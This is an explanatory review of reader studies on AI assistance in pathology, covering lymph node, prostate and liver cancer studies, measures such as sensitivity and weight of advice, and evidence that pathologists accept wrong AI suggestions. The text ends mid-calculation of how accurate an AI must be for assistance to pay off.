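# AI assistance for pathologists in reader studies: speed, sensitivity and the acceptance of wrong advice under workload pressure

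## How pathologists read slides with AI prompts and how this is tested

Pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue, such as a lymph node or a bowel polyp. A laboratory sets the tissue in paraffin, slices it thinly, mounts the slices on glass and stains them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour the tissue purple and pink. The pathologist examines the slide, traditionally under a microscope, and writes the diagnosis on which treatment depends. A growing number of laboratories now scan the slides into whole-slide images, high-resolution files of up to several gigabytes that the pathologist pans and zooms on a monitor.

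Once a slide is digitized, software can examine it too. The usual argument for using software is workload. *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* reports that the shortage of pathologists is growing while cases become more numerous and more complex. With the AI tools discussed here, the pathologist still makes the diagnosis, and the AI supplies prompts. A prompt is anything the AI shows, such as an outline around a suspicious spot, a suggested diagnosis or a number.

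Researchers test such tools in reader studies, in which several pathologists diagnose a fixed set of cases under controlled conditions, sometimes with the AI's output (assisted reading) and sometimes without it (unassisted reading). The researchers score both sets of answers against a reference diagnosis, the best answer they could establish by other means, and often compare reading times as well.

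### What the pathologist is doing

Much of a pathologist's work is searching. In a patient with breast cancer, the pathologist checks lymph nodes from the armpit for tumour spread, which helps determine the stage of the disease and the treatment. A deposit of more than 2 mm is a macrometastasis, one of 0.2 to 2 mm is a micrometastasis, and anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells, which staging rules exclude from the count of positive nodes. Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, describe the search as slow and mentally fatiguing, partly because deposits can be tiny and normal cells in the node, such as immune cells called histiocytes, can resemble tumour. Immunohistochemistry (IHC), an extra stain that makes chosen cells stand out, helps a lot, but it takes time and money, and hospitals differ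 in how much they use it.

A bowel polyp is in plain view on the slide, so the pathologist only has to decide what it is, for instance a tubular adenoma or a villous one. Classifying liver cancers is a harder version of the same task. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) covers the two most common cancers that arise in the liver, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma. Even specialists can find them difficult to tell apart, and a mistake is serious because doctors widely accept a liver transplant as treatment for the first and often rule it out for the second.

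After diagnosing cancer, pathologists grade it. In a prostate biopsy, they assign a Gleason score, which describes how much the cancer's growth pattern differs from that of normal glands.

Pathologists also estimate quantities such as tumour cell percentage, the share of all cells in a piece of tissue that are tumour cells. A laboratory needs this figure before it runs a genetic test, because too little tumour DNA in the sample can make the test miss a mutation. The threshold for direct DNA sequencing is 25%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain that people are bad at this because the percentage is based on the number of cells rather than the area they cover. Tumour cells are often much larger than the inflammatory cells around them, so pathologists have to correct for size. Counting by hand would be more accurate but takes far too long, so pathologists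 look briefly and estimate, and their estimates differ widely.

### What a prompt looks like, and when it appears

Marking regions on a slide suits search tasks. LYNA, the assistant built by the Google team behind the lymph node study, outlines regions in cyan where the algorithm is highly confident of tumour and in green where it is moderately confident. If the algorithm finds three or more high-confidence regions, LYNA shows all of them and no green ones. If it finds fewer, LYNA adds the best green candidates, up to three outlines in total. Steiner and colleagues chose this rule to avoid showing readers many scattered false alarms. AI can also mark individual cells. In *Accuracy and efficiency of an artificial intelligence tool when counting breast mitoses*, the AI pre-marks dividing cells and the reader accepts or rejects each one.

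When pathologists are choosing between diagnoses, the prompt is normally a label with a probability. Pathologists using the liver tool cropped a patch of tumour from the slide, uploaded it, and within seconds saw a probability for each of the two cancers and a heatmap of the areas that best fitted each. Some screens also show a tag rating the model's confidence as high or low, as in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*. For tumour cell percentage, the natural prompt is a number. This gives the pathologist more room to compromise than a mark or a label does, because the final estimate can fall anywhere between the AI's figure and the pathologist's own.

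The effect of a prompt can depend on when the pathologist sees it. In concurrent use, prompts such as LYNA's outlines are on the screen while the pathologist reads, and the pathologist can go straight to them. In second-reader use, the pathologist makes a diagnosis before seeing the prompt, so the prompt can neither improve nor worsen the first search. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, authorised one second-reader product, Paige Prostate, as the first AI software designed to point to the area of a prostate biopsy most likely to hold cancer. Its *DEVICE* entry in AccessGUDID, the US device database, describes how the pathologist completes an initial review and the software, if it has detected suspicious tissue, then supplies the coordinates of a single location for another look.

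An AI can also sort cases before a pathologist opens them. Litjens, Sánchez and colleagues (2016) found in *Deep learning as a tool for increased accuracy and efficiency* that software could identify every slide in the study with prostate cancer, or with a micro- or macrometastasis of breast cancer, while setting apart 30–40% of the benign and normal slides. This could save a lot of work, but it also carries a large risk, because a slide that the software wrongly sets apart may get a hurried look or none.

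These details affect results enough to concern regulators. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of radiology software, lists factors that may affect performance: the timing of the prompt, the shape of the mark and its distance from the abnormality, the number of marks, and what users know about the abnormalities the device is meant to detect. The guidance excludes triage software, which sorts cases and falls in a separate device class.

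### A crossover study, step by step

The standard design is a crossover with washout, in which every reader sees every case twice, weeks apart, once with AI assistance and once without. The LYNA study is a good example.

The researchers selected 70 images from 50 cases in two archived tissue collections, some negative, some with micrometastases and some with macrometastases. An earlier pilot had suggested that pathologists could read 60 to 80 images in a three-hour session at a roughly normal pace. The researchers included extra micrometastases because there would otherwise have been too few for a statistical comparison. This made it an enriched case set, which has a larger share of diseased or difficult cases than routine work. Enrichment can be substantial. In *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection*, only 19 of the 80 slides that pathologists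 read were negative.

Three experienced pathologists, none of whom took part as readers, then set the reference diagnosis by independently examining each slide in both the ordinary stain and IHC. They disagreed on three cases, each time because a deposit was near the border between two size categories, and settled these by measuring or counting cells. The readers would see only the ordinary stain, so the researchers could judge their answers against a diagnosis based on more information. For the liver slides, a single specialist rather than a panel confirmed the original diagnoses after reviewing the stains, reports and clinical findings.

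Six pathologists then read the images. None specialised in breast pathology or used digital slides in daily practice, so each session opened with five training images. The researchers randomly assigned readers to begin either with or without assistance. They also divided the images into blocks with a similar mix of cases, so that tiredness late in a session would not mostly affect one kind of slide. An administrator sat with each reader and recorded the time from opening an image to the spoken verdict. The researchers asked readers to work at a normal clinical pace and, to encourage this, did not tell them exactly how many images there were.

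After at least four weeks of ordinary practice, the readers reviewed the same images in the same order, this time with assistance on the images they had first read without it, and without assistance on the rest. This gap, called the washout, gives pathologists time to forget the slides so that they diagnose each one again rather than remember it. Researchers disagree on how long this takes. Kiani and colleagues allowed at least two weeks, following the College of American Pathologists, whereas the polyp study *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Digital System for Histologic Classification* allowed at least twelve.

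This design compares each pathologist's readings with and without AI assistance on the same slides, so stronger readers or easier cases cannot explain better results with assistance. The statistical model estimates the effect of assistance while allowing for differences in reader skill and slide difficulty, and for a possible difference between the first and second sessions.

A quicker alternative omits the washout and matches second-reader use. In *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for routine gastric biopsy*, each pathologist recorded a classification unaided and then immediately recorded a second one with the AI's help, so any change between the two is easy to see.

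### Scoring the answers

Researchers score a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a node contains tumour, using four counts. Suppose a pathologist reads 100 slides, of which 40 contain tumour according to the reference diagnosis.

| | Reference: tumour | Reference: no tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist answers "tumour" | 34 | 3 |
| Pathologist answers "no tumour" | 6 | 57 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

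Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, here 34/40, or 85%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy, here 57/60, or 95%. A study needs both, since a reader who answered "tumour" every time would have 100% sensitivity and zero specificity. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 91% in the table, but it changes with the mix of cases even if the reader's skill stays the same. This is one reason to be careful with accuracy from an enriched set.

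Researchers decide, in part, what counts as an error. In the LYNA study, a reader who found a micrometastasis but classed it as isolated tumour cells got the same score as one who had overlooked it.

### Names for going wrong with an AI

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, and Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis on computer advice to family doctors, separates the errors it produces into two kinds:

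- A commission error is the acceptance of a wrong prompt. The AI outlines a clump of histiocytes and the pathologist reports a metastasis.
- An omission error is a failure to act because no prompt called for action. The AI leaves a micrometastasis unmarked, and the pathologist, seeing no outline, reports the node as clear.

Both terms describe a final answer, which alone can't show whether the AI did any harm, because that pathologist might have mistaken the histiocytes for tumour anyway. To find out, researchers compare it with the same person's judgment without the AI. They call the result a negative consultation if wrong advice turned a correct judgment into a wrong one. For example, a pathologist recognises a hepatocellular carcinoma but switches to cholangiocarcinoma after the AI gives that as more probable. In a positive consultation, the pathologist first chooses the wrong liver cancer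 and corrects the diagnosis after receiving correct advice.

Numbers need something finer, because an estimate can move without flipping from right to wrong. Anchoring is the pull of a suggested value on the final judgment, even where the pathologist does not adopt the suggestion outright. Rosbach and colleagues set out a common measure of it, the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's value} - \text{first estimate}}$$

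A weight of 0 means that the reader kept the first estimate, and 1 means that the reader adopted the AI's value. For example, a pathologist correctly estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue patch are tumour cells, the AI shows 60%, and the pathologist ends at 50%, for a weight of 0.5. On a second patch, the pathologist correctly estimates 20%, the AI shows 40%, and the final answer is 30%. The weight is again 0.5 and the error is again ten percentage points, but this time the estimate has crossed the 25% threshold for sequencing. If "correct" means being on the right side of the threshold, only the second case is a negative consultation, so a count of negative consultations can miss a good deal of anchoring.

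It is generally reasonable for readers to move about halfway towards advice that is well meant and independent of their own estimate, so a weight above zero is not in itself a fault. In experiments, people tend to move only about 30% of the way. The problem arises when readers give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

### The dispute

Supporters of AI assistance cite average results over a whole set of slides, where assisted pathologists often find more and take less time. Steiner and colleagues report that pathologists with LYNA were more accurate than unassisted pathologists or the algorithm alone. Critics focus on the slides on which the AI was wrong. In their systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) write that most research shows decision support improving overall performance but often fails to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

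The same experiment can support both positions. In the liver study, assistance made no statistically significant difference to the mean accuracy of all eleven pathologists, but accuracy rose on slides where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 slides, suppose the AI is right on 900, prevents a mistaken diagnosis on 5% of those, and misleads pathologists on 20% of the other 100. It would then add 45 correct diagnoses and lose 20. The study could report a net gain of 25 while a critic pointed to the 20 patients whose pathologist would have been right without the AI, and both would be telling the truth. Outside pathology, Goddard recounts a 1999 experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which diagnostic software led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and to drop it for a wrong one in 6%.

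With numbers like these, most people would probably accept the net gain. It is harder to agree on how stable the numbers are. The balance depends on how often the AI is wrong, which may vary between hospitals' slides, and on how often pathologists accept its wrong advice, which may vary with how many cases are waiting.

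## Evidence that assistance finds more small tumours and saves time

Supporters of AI assistance first point to the tumours that pathologists miss. Steiner and colleagues cite an experiment in which pathologists working under simulated time limits, at about a minute per slide, found on average only 38% of the micrometastases in lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Without a time limit, the figure was 89%. Pathologists also miss tumours outside experiments. In older studies, IHC revealed tumour in 12% to 29% of the cases that pathologists had called negative from a single section in the ordinary stain.

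The search also takes a long time. At Linkou Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan, an operation for stomach cancer yields about 38 lymph nodes on average, and any of them may hold a few tumour cells. A prostate biopsy typically consists of 12 to 18 thin cylinders of tissue, called cores, according to *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026). *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* (2025) describes recent international guidelines that require pathologists to report details such as tumour length and growth along nerves for every core. Fewer pathologists are available to do this work. In the United States, their number fell by 18% between 2007 and 2017 while their workload rose by 42%, according to figures cited by Vazzano, Challa and colleagues in *AI for pathologists* (2026).

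The usual safeguards are unlikely to catch a tumour that nobody has noticed. IHC can settle whether a suspicious spot is cancer, but a pathologist who has seen nothing suspicious has no reason to order it, as Raciti, Sue and colleagues note in *Novel Artificial Intelligence System Increases the Detection of Prostate Cancer* (2020). A second pathologist might catch the tumour, but hospitals that arrange second readings generally use them to confirm cancers, not to check benign diagnoses. Software can examine every part of every slide without getting tired. It tends to raise more false alarms than a pathologist would, but pathologists are good at dismissing those. Supporters therefore expect the two together to do better than either alone, with pathologists spending their time judging suspicious areas instead of searching for them.

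### Lymph nodes

In an early test from 2018, six pathologists detected 83.3% of micrometastases unassisted and 91.2% with outlines drawn by LYNA, Google's lymph node assistant. Across 19 micrometastasis slides, their correct readings rose from 95 to 104 out of 114. Nine more correct readings are weak evidence for such a famous result, although five of the six pathologists improved. With assistance, they never called a healthy node positive, even though LYNA had outlined areas on several of the 24 negative slides, including a patch of dead fat that it marked with high confidence. They also rated micrometastases as much easier to diagnose with assistance. All of the researchers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and held its stock.

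A larger gain came from the stomach cancer study *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection* (2022), in which six pathologists read 80 slides twice, two to three weeks apart. Their task was bigger than in the LYNA study because they had to count all the positive and negative nodes on each slide. The software outlined and labelled every node and highlighted suspected tumour. With this help, median reading time fell from 161.2 to 110.5 seconds per slide. Some of the researchers were from aetherAI, a Taiwanese company that makes pathology software.

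The table gives the results of both studies by type of slide, with the unassisted figure first. The percentages are sensitivity for slides with tumour and specificity for slides without.

| Slide contains | Breast: mean seconds | Breast: correct | Stomach: median seconds | Stomach: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour | 137 → 111 | No significant change | 178.9 → 127.7 | 93.9% → 84.2% |
| Isolated tumour cells | 145 → 124 | Not scored | 139.7 → 103.4 | 68.0% → 96.2% |
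| Micrometastasis | 117 → 61 | 83.3% → 91.2% | 142.2 → 99.4 | 81.9% → 95.8% |
| Macrometastasis | 39 → 34 | No significant change | 166.7 → 112.2 | 99.3% → 100% |

In both studies, assistance improved detection most for small deposits. Pathologists rarely overlook a macrometastasis, so software can add little there. In the breast study, the time differences for macrometastases and isolated tumour cells were not statistically significant. In the stomach study, assistance saved a lot of time even on macrometastases, probably because the pathologist still had to count the remaining nodes after finding the large deposit, and the software had already made a provisional count.

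In the stomach study, assisted readers made 43 more correct calls across the slides with tumour, but they also called healthy slides positive 11 more times. Nearly all of the errors that the software prompted came from three slides, each of which misled five or six of the six pathologists. The researchers argue, plausibly, that IHC and a look at the original tumour would have cleared up those three, and they recommend IHC whenever a find would change the patient's stage. The trade-off also looks better in this test set, where three-quarters of the slides contain tumour, than it would in routine work.

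In a small Swedish study, *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer* (Gorczynski, Tarján and Neittaanmäki, 2026), two experienced pathologists read 29 slides without AI and then read them again with it two weeks later. Both diagnosed every slide correctly without AI, so only their speed could improve. The median reading time fell from 9 to 4.2 seconds for one pathologist and from 12 to 4 seconds for the other. No slide contained only micrometastases, so the study doesn't show whether AI helps pathologists find small tumours.

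Reading time fell most steeply on the ten slides without tumour. One pathologist's mean on these went from 49 seconds to 13, and the other's from 108 seconds to 8.7. Nine seconds is very little time to search a slide of lymph node tissue, so the second pathologist was probably relying on the absence of AI marks. This did no harm here because the AI found every metastasis in the set.

These savings don't match those in the rest of the literature. Gorczynski and colleagues cite a much larger multicentre study of bladder cancer nodes in which mean review time fell by about 23%. Steiner and colleagues estimate a likely saving of about 20% in ordinary breast cancer work, and the saving for stomach cancer was 31.5%. A saving of between a fifth and a third looks like a fair summary for lymph nodes.

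### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm takes time even when the pathologist rejects it, because they still have to look at it. In the stomach cancer study, pathologists reading healthy slides with assistance took a median of 146.3 seconds when the software had raised a false alarm and 119.1 seconds when it had not. The difference of about 27 seconds is more than half of the average saving per slide. The median for slides with false alarms was still lower than the unassisted median for healthy slides.

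Some of the 27 seconds may be due to the slides themselves, since tissue that misleads software can also slow a pathologist down. The Swedish results support this, because the AI wrongly marked four of the ten healthy slides, and both pathologists had been slower than average on those four before they saw any marks. With assistance, they took a mean of 19.8 and 15 seconds on the marked slides, compared with roughly 8 and 5 seconds on the six unmarked ones. The false marks covered at most 0.026% of the tissue, so a glance was usually enough to check them.

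*Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (2021) tested the program Paige Prostate on 600 biopsy specimens from 100 patients. The program's specificity was 93% per specimen but only 78% per patient, because a healthy patient has several specimens and a false alarm on any one of them makes the patient's result a false positive. A pathologist who signs out whole cases would therefore meet false alarms more often than expected from the per-specimen figure.

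### Comparison with an extra stain

Comparing AI assistance only with unassisted reading of the ordinary stain is a weak test, because many laboratories can order IHC. Vazzano and colleagues had five pathologists and a trainee read 172 lymph node slides with the ordinary stain alone, then with a commercial app from Visiopharm, and finally with IHC. Visiopharm had trained the app on breast and colon cancer, but the slides covered 12 types of tumour. In the averages below, IHC is best on every measure.

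| | Ordinary stain | With AI | With IHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 54.7 s | 42.1 s | 26.2 s |
| Median time | 30 s | 19 s | 10 s |
| Sensitivity | 88.65% | 89.13% | 95.41% |
| Specificity | 96.44% | 96.12% | 98.55% |

The app saved 12.6 seconds a slide, or 23%, and made almost no difference to accuracy. IHC saved more than twice as much time and cut the average number of wrong diagnoses from 11.5 to 4.6. But IHC also adds the cost of the stain and a wait while the laboratory prepares it, which the reading times don't include. An AI needs no new section of tissue, so a laboratory could run it on every node and keep IHC for the doubtful ones. Vazzano and colleagues suggest that this would reduce the number of stains, but they did not test it.

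They report that the differences in accuracy among the three methods were not statistically significant. With their test, however, no difference could have been. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on six pairs of scores, one pair per reader. The lowest p-value this test can produce with six pairs is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = 0.03125,$$

and it does so only when all six readers change in the same direction. Correcting for three comparisons triples this to 0.09375, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison of sensitivity with IHC and with AI gave exactly 0.09375. In other words, every reader was evidently more sensitive with the stain, and the paper lists the result as no significant difference.

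Every reader used the ordinary stain first, AI second and IHC third, so practice could have made the later rounds faster. Steiner and colleagues varied the order, which let them measure such an effect. In their second session, readers were 12 seconds faster on micrometastases and 23 seconds faster on negative slides, whether or not they had assistance. Practice alone could therefore account for the saving of 12.6 seconds. The design, if anything, favoured the app on accuracy, because the researchers used its map, along with both stains, to establish the reference diagnosis.

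### Prostate biopsies: finding the cancer

The best-known prostate studies tested Paige Prostate, and employees of its maker, Paige, did most of the research. In the 2020 study by Raciti and colleagues, three general pathologists read slides of prostate cores with and without an early version of the program, about four weeks apart. The analysis covered 232 slides, 93 of them with cancer. With the program, average sensitivity rose from 74% to 90% overall and from 46% to 83% for tumours under 0.6 mm. Specificity fell from 97% to 95%, a drop small enough to be chance.

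The readers corrected 61 of their 87 original errors. They also got 22 slides wrong that they had first got right. The program had classified 17 of those 22 correctly, so bad advice can't explain most of these reversals. Pathologists sometimes disagree with themselves when they see a slide again, and this inconsistency probably produced a few of the 61 corrections too.

In *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains*, Raciti, Sue and colleagues (2023) tested a later version on 610 slides of tissue prepared at 218 institutions. Paige paid for this study too. The abstract lists 18 pathologists, but according to the methods section 16 completed the study, which matches the 9,760 pairs of readings. Each pathologist diagnosed a slide unaided, then immediately reviewed it again with the program's output. Average sensitivity rose from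 88.7% to 96.6%, and specificity from 97.3% to 98.0%.

These figures count every deferral as correct. Pathologists could defer a slide to ask for more information, such as IHC or a second opinion, and the researchers reasoned that these extra steps would most likely have led to the right answer. Of the 341 readings that went from wrong to right, 59 changed from benign to cancer and 15 from cancer to benign. The other 267, nearly four out of five, must have changed from a wrong diagnosis to a deferral, which means the program helped by making the pathologist doubt a mistake.

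That is still valuable, because a pathologist who is in doubt orders a stain instead of signing the report, though this means extra work for the laboratory. But the pathologists also reached the correct diagnosis on 288 readings that they had first deferred, which would save stains and consultations.

*Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* (2026), a review of the wider field, places the Paige result in a body of evidence that goes well beyond tests of software on its own. But it presents this evidence as stronger support for evaluating AI in supervised use than for claiming that it is useful everywhere.

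### Prostate biopsies: grading it

Grading has no right answer as clear as the one IHC can give for a metastasis, so researchers measure agreement with specialists. Pathologists sort Gleason scores into five grade groups, from 1 for the least aggressive cancers to 5 for the most. In *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (2020), also from Google, 20 general pathologists graded 240 biopsies with and without assistance, at least four weeks apart. Half of them saw each case with assistance first, which guards against the practice effect. The pathologists agreed with the majority of a specialist panel on 69.7% of biopsies without assistance and 75.3% with it.

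Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, ran a similar test with an AI that their group at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands had built. Fourteen readers, three of them trainees, graded 160 biopsies with assistance, and the main comparison used the 100 that they had also graded unassisted at least three months earlier. The measure was quadratically weighted kappa:

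$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of biopsies to which the reader gave grade $i$ and the specialists gave grade $j$, with benign tissue as grade 0, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the difference between grades, an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one.

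The median kappa rose from 0.799 to 0.872, slightly above the AI's 0.854. The assisted reading always came second, so practice may have helped, but two results count against practice as the main explanation. Agreement was also high on the 60 biopsies that readers had never seen. In a second experiment, with 12 of the readers and 87 biopsies from an outside collection, the median rose from 0.733 to 0.786, while the AI alone reached 0.748.

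Readers also agreed more with one another. Median kappa between pairs rose from 0.737 to 0.859, a larger increase than in their agreement with the specialists. Less variation is welcome, because a patient's grade should not depend on who reads the slide. But readers who see the same suggestion will tend to agree whether or not it is right, so the increase in agreement with the specialists is better evidence of improvement.

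### What an extra find is worth

Finding more tumour does not necessarily help more patients. Steiner and colleagues note that breast cancer patients with micrometastases do worse than those with clear nodes, but the difference can be small. In stomach cancer, researchers disagree about whether very small deposits affect survival, although US guidelines from 2021 recommend chemotherapy after surgery for some patients who have them.

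The case is stronger in prostate cancer. Many men with low-risk disease now have regular monitoring instead of immediate treatment, and doctors choose between the two partly by how many biopsy cores contain cancer. In a survey that Raciti and colleagues cite, 94% of oncologists and surgeons used that number to judge the extent of the tumour. Missing the cancer in one core can therefore matter even if the pathologist finds it in another.

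### Where the seconds come from

Assistance saves time on a slide with a small tumour because the prompt directs the pathologist straight to the deposit, which ends the search early. LYNA nearly halved the time for micrometastases this way. The 2020 Paige study shows a weaker version of the same pattern, with 13 seconds saved on slides with cancer and only 5 on benign ones.

Most slides in routine work contain no tumour, so the overall time saving depends mainly on them. Steiner and colleagues based their estimate of a 20% saving on a workload with roughly 75% negative slides and 5% to 10% micrometastases. For example, a set of 100 slides might include 75 negative slides, 8 with micrometastases and 17 with macrometastases. At the speeds in the LYNA study, reading them would take about 198 minutes unassisted and 157 minutes with assistance. Of the 41 minutes saved, more than 32 would come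 from the negative slides and only about 7 from the micrometastases.

Pathologists save time on a negative slide by searching it less thoroughly. The reduction in reading time on slides without tumour varied widely between studies: about 8% in the 2020 Paige study, 19% with LYNA, 29% in the stomach study, and 74% and 92% for the two Swedish pathologists. Steiner and colleagues think the saving requires trust in the software, which their readers probably built up during the sessions. The display also matters. In their pilot, a heatmap in a separate window did not save time in the same way as outlines on the slide.

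A quicker search is harmless as long as the AI marks every tumour. LYNA marked at least one region on every slide with metastasis, and the Swedish AI also missed none, so neither study could show what happens when a hurried pathologist reads a slide with a tumour the AI has not marked.

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate for second-reader use, in which the pathologist sees the AI's prompt only after searching the slide. The second look can only add reading time, so any saving has to come from stains and consultations that the pathologist no longer needs. Accordingly, the 2023 study by Raciti and colleagues measured efficiency by deferrals rather than reading time.

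### From seconds per slide to a working day

Studies measure reading time in different ways. An observer timed the readers in the LYNA study, while the Swedish pathologists timed themselves with a stopwatch, which is awkward when a reading lasts four seconds. Raciti and colleagues (2020) found that reading time fell from 63 to 55 seconds with assistance, but they excluded any slide that took a pathologist more than five minutes, because of technical problems with their time tracking. The excluded slides may include the hardest ones, where assistance could save or add the most time. Bulten and colleagues did not time their readers. Most of the readers said that the AI made them faster, but self-reports are weak evidence of time saved.

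The measured time saving also depends on the choice of average. The second Swedish pathologist saved 8 seconds per slide by the median and nearly 38 by the mean, because a few slow slides took up much of the unassisted time. The median describes a typical slide, but the mean is more useful for estimating the length of a working day, since multiplying it by the number of slides gives the total.

A large percentage saving can amount to a modest amount of time. The stomach cancer researchers multiplied their average saving of 50.7 seconds per slide by the 1,294 slides of this kind that their hospital handled in 2019, and got about 1,000 minutes a year for the whole department, or some four minutes per working day. Because an AI for a single task saves time only on that task, a department would need several such tools, or one for a very common specimen, to change how many cases it can handle.

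Prostate biopsies are closer to that. With 12 to 18 cores per patient, the 8 seconds saved per slide in the 2020 Paige study would come to about two minutes per patient, if each core had its own slide. The pathologist would still have to write the report. *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies* (2023) mentions a much larger "possible" reduction of 65.5% in diagnostic time from earlier work, but that work compared the program with pathologists and did not time the same pathologists with and without it.

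The time saved per slide does not account for the time a laboratory may lose by switching to screens or the time needed to build the tool. All of these studies compare assisted reading with unassisted reading on a screen. Steiner and colleagues acknowledge that reading on a screen can be slightly slower than using a microscope, especially for pathologists who are new to it, so a laboratory that goes digital in order to use AI may lose some of the saving. To build their tool, the Swedish group had an expert draw 3,437 annotations by hand. If each took half a minute, that would be almost 29 hours of work. At the 17 seconds per slide that the first pathologist saved on average, the department would need to read about 6,000 slides to save that much time. Gorczynski and colleagues leave the actual break-even point to future research.

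### Which tasks and readers gain most

Assistance helps most with tumours that a pathologist would recognise on sight but might not find. Results are less consistent when the tissue is hard to classify. Gleason grading improved in both studies, but in the liver cancer study the whole group's average accuracy did not change significantly. Assistance can also fail in search tasks. One macrometastasis in the LYNA set looked so much like normal tissue that all six assisted pathologists called the slide negative, although LYNA had outlined the tumour. Four of them had also missed it without assistance.

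Readers who start out weaker than the AI have the most to gain. In the main experiment by Bulten and colleagues, ten of the fourteen readers initially scored below the AI, and nine of those ten improved, while none of the four who had scored above it did. The largest improvements were among readers with less than 15 years of experience. On the harder outside collection, all but one reader improved, and experience made no clear difference.

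The larger Paige study provides weaker evidence of the same pattern. Sensitivity rose by 8.5 percentage points among general pathologists and by 3.9 among specialists in urological pathology, but there were only two specialists, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Hospitals where a generalist reads the biopsies and has no specialist to ask probably have the most to gain, but they also have nobody else on hand to notice when the AI is wrong.

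## What pathologists do when the AI is wrong

A study can report a clear average gain even if its pathologists accepted every wrong prompt from the AI, so evidence for caution has to come from separate results for the slides where the AI was wrong. Few pathology studies report these results, and *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* still describes automation bias as "an important but incompletely characterised risk" in the field.

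### The liver cancer experiment

Kiani and colleagues had eleven pathologists at Stanford diagnose 80 liver tumours twice, once with the AI and once without. Half of the slides showed hepatocellular carcinoma and half showed cholangiocarcinoma, and the pathologists had to choose between the two. The AI's answer depended on which patch of tumour the pathologist uploaded, so it could be right for one pathologist and wrong for another on the same slide. Overall, the AI was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the pathologists working without it.

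With assistance, the pathologists got 804 of 880 readings right (91.4%), compared with 790 without it. The odds of a correct diagnosis are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so 90% accuracy means odds of 9. In the researchers' regression model, assistance multiplied these odds by 1.281 (the odds ratio), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.882 to 1.862, which is compatible with a small harm as well as a useful gain.

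The results changed when Kiani and colleagues separated the readings by whether the AI was right. A correct prediction multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.289 (interval 2.360 to 7.794), while a wrong one multiplied them by 0.253 (interval 0.126 to 0.507). Both effects held at every level of experience, including among specialists who had diagnosed these two cancers in daily practice for at least eight years.

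The paper also reports a significant overall gain (odds ratio 1.499, p = 0.045) in an analysis of nine of the eleven pathologists. This result deserves less weight than the one for all eleven, because the analysis left out the only group that got worse with the AI. That group was two recently qualified pathologists who did not fit the study's three experience groups. They were the most accurate group without the AI, at 96.9%, but fell to 93.1% with it, so excluding them was bound to raise the average gain.

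Kiani and colleagues suspected that pathologists leaned on the AI more when the tumour was difficult. They used tumour grade as a measure of difficulty, because a grade 3 cancer has lost most of its resemblance to the tissue it grew from. Their percentages and confidence intervals are precise enough to work out the number of readings behind them:

| | Readings | Correct unassisted | Correct assisted |
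|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2, all | 770 | 706 (92%) | 722 (94%) |
| – AI right | 666 | Not reported | 654 (98%) |
| – AI wrong | 104 | Not reported | 68 (65%) |
| Grade 3, all | 110 | 84 (76%) | 82 (75%) |
| – AI right | 75 | Not reported | 71 (95%) |
| – AI wrong | 35 | Not reported | 11 (31%) |

The whole net gain from AI assistance came from the easier tumours. On grade 3 tumours, where a pathologist would most want a second opinion, the AI was right on only 68% of readings and assistance made no useful difference. When the AI was wrong on these tumours, the pathologists were right less than a third of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

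The AI's influence probably doesn't explain all of that 31%. A slide that the AI gets wrong may well be hard for people too, and a pathologist who cropped an unrepresentative patch could have caused both the AI's error and their own. There were also only 35 such readings. And the pathologists had no patient history, blood tests or extra stains, any of which could have exposed a wrong suggestion in practice. But the regression still showed a large drop when it compared assisted and unassisted readings of the slides where the AI erred.

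### How accurate the AI has to be

The two odds ratios give a rough idea of how good an AI must be before assistance pays. Suppose a pathologist is right on 90% of slides without help, which means odds of 9. When the AI is right, the odds become 9 × 4.289, or 38.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 97.5%. When the AI is wrong, they become 9 × 0.253, or 2.28, an accuracy of about 69.5%. A right prompt therefore adds 7.5 percentage points and a wrong one takes away 20.5. If the AI is right on a share $q$ of cases, gains and losses cancel when

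$$7.5\,q = 20.5\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{20.5}{7.5 + 20.5} \approx 0.73.$$

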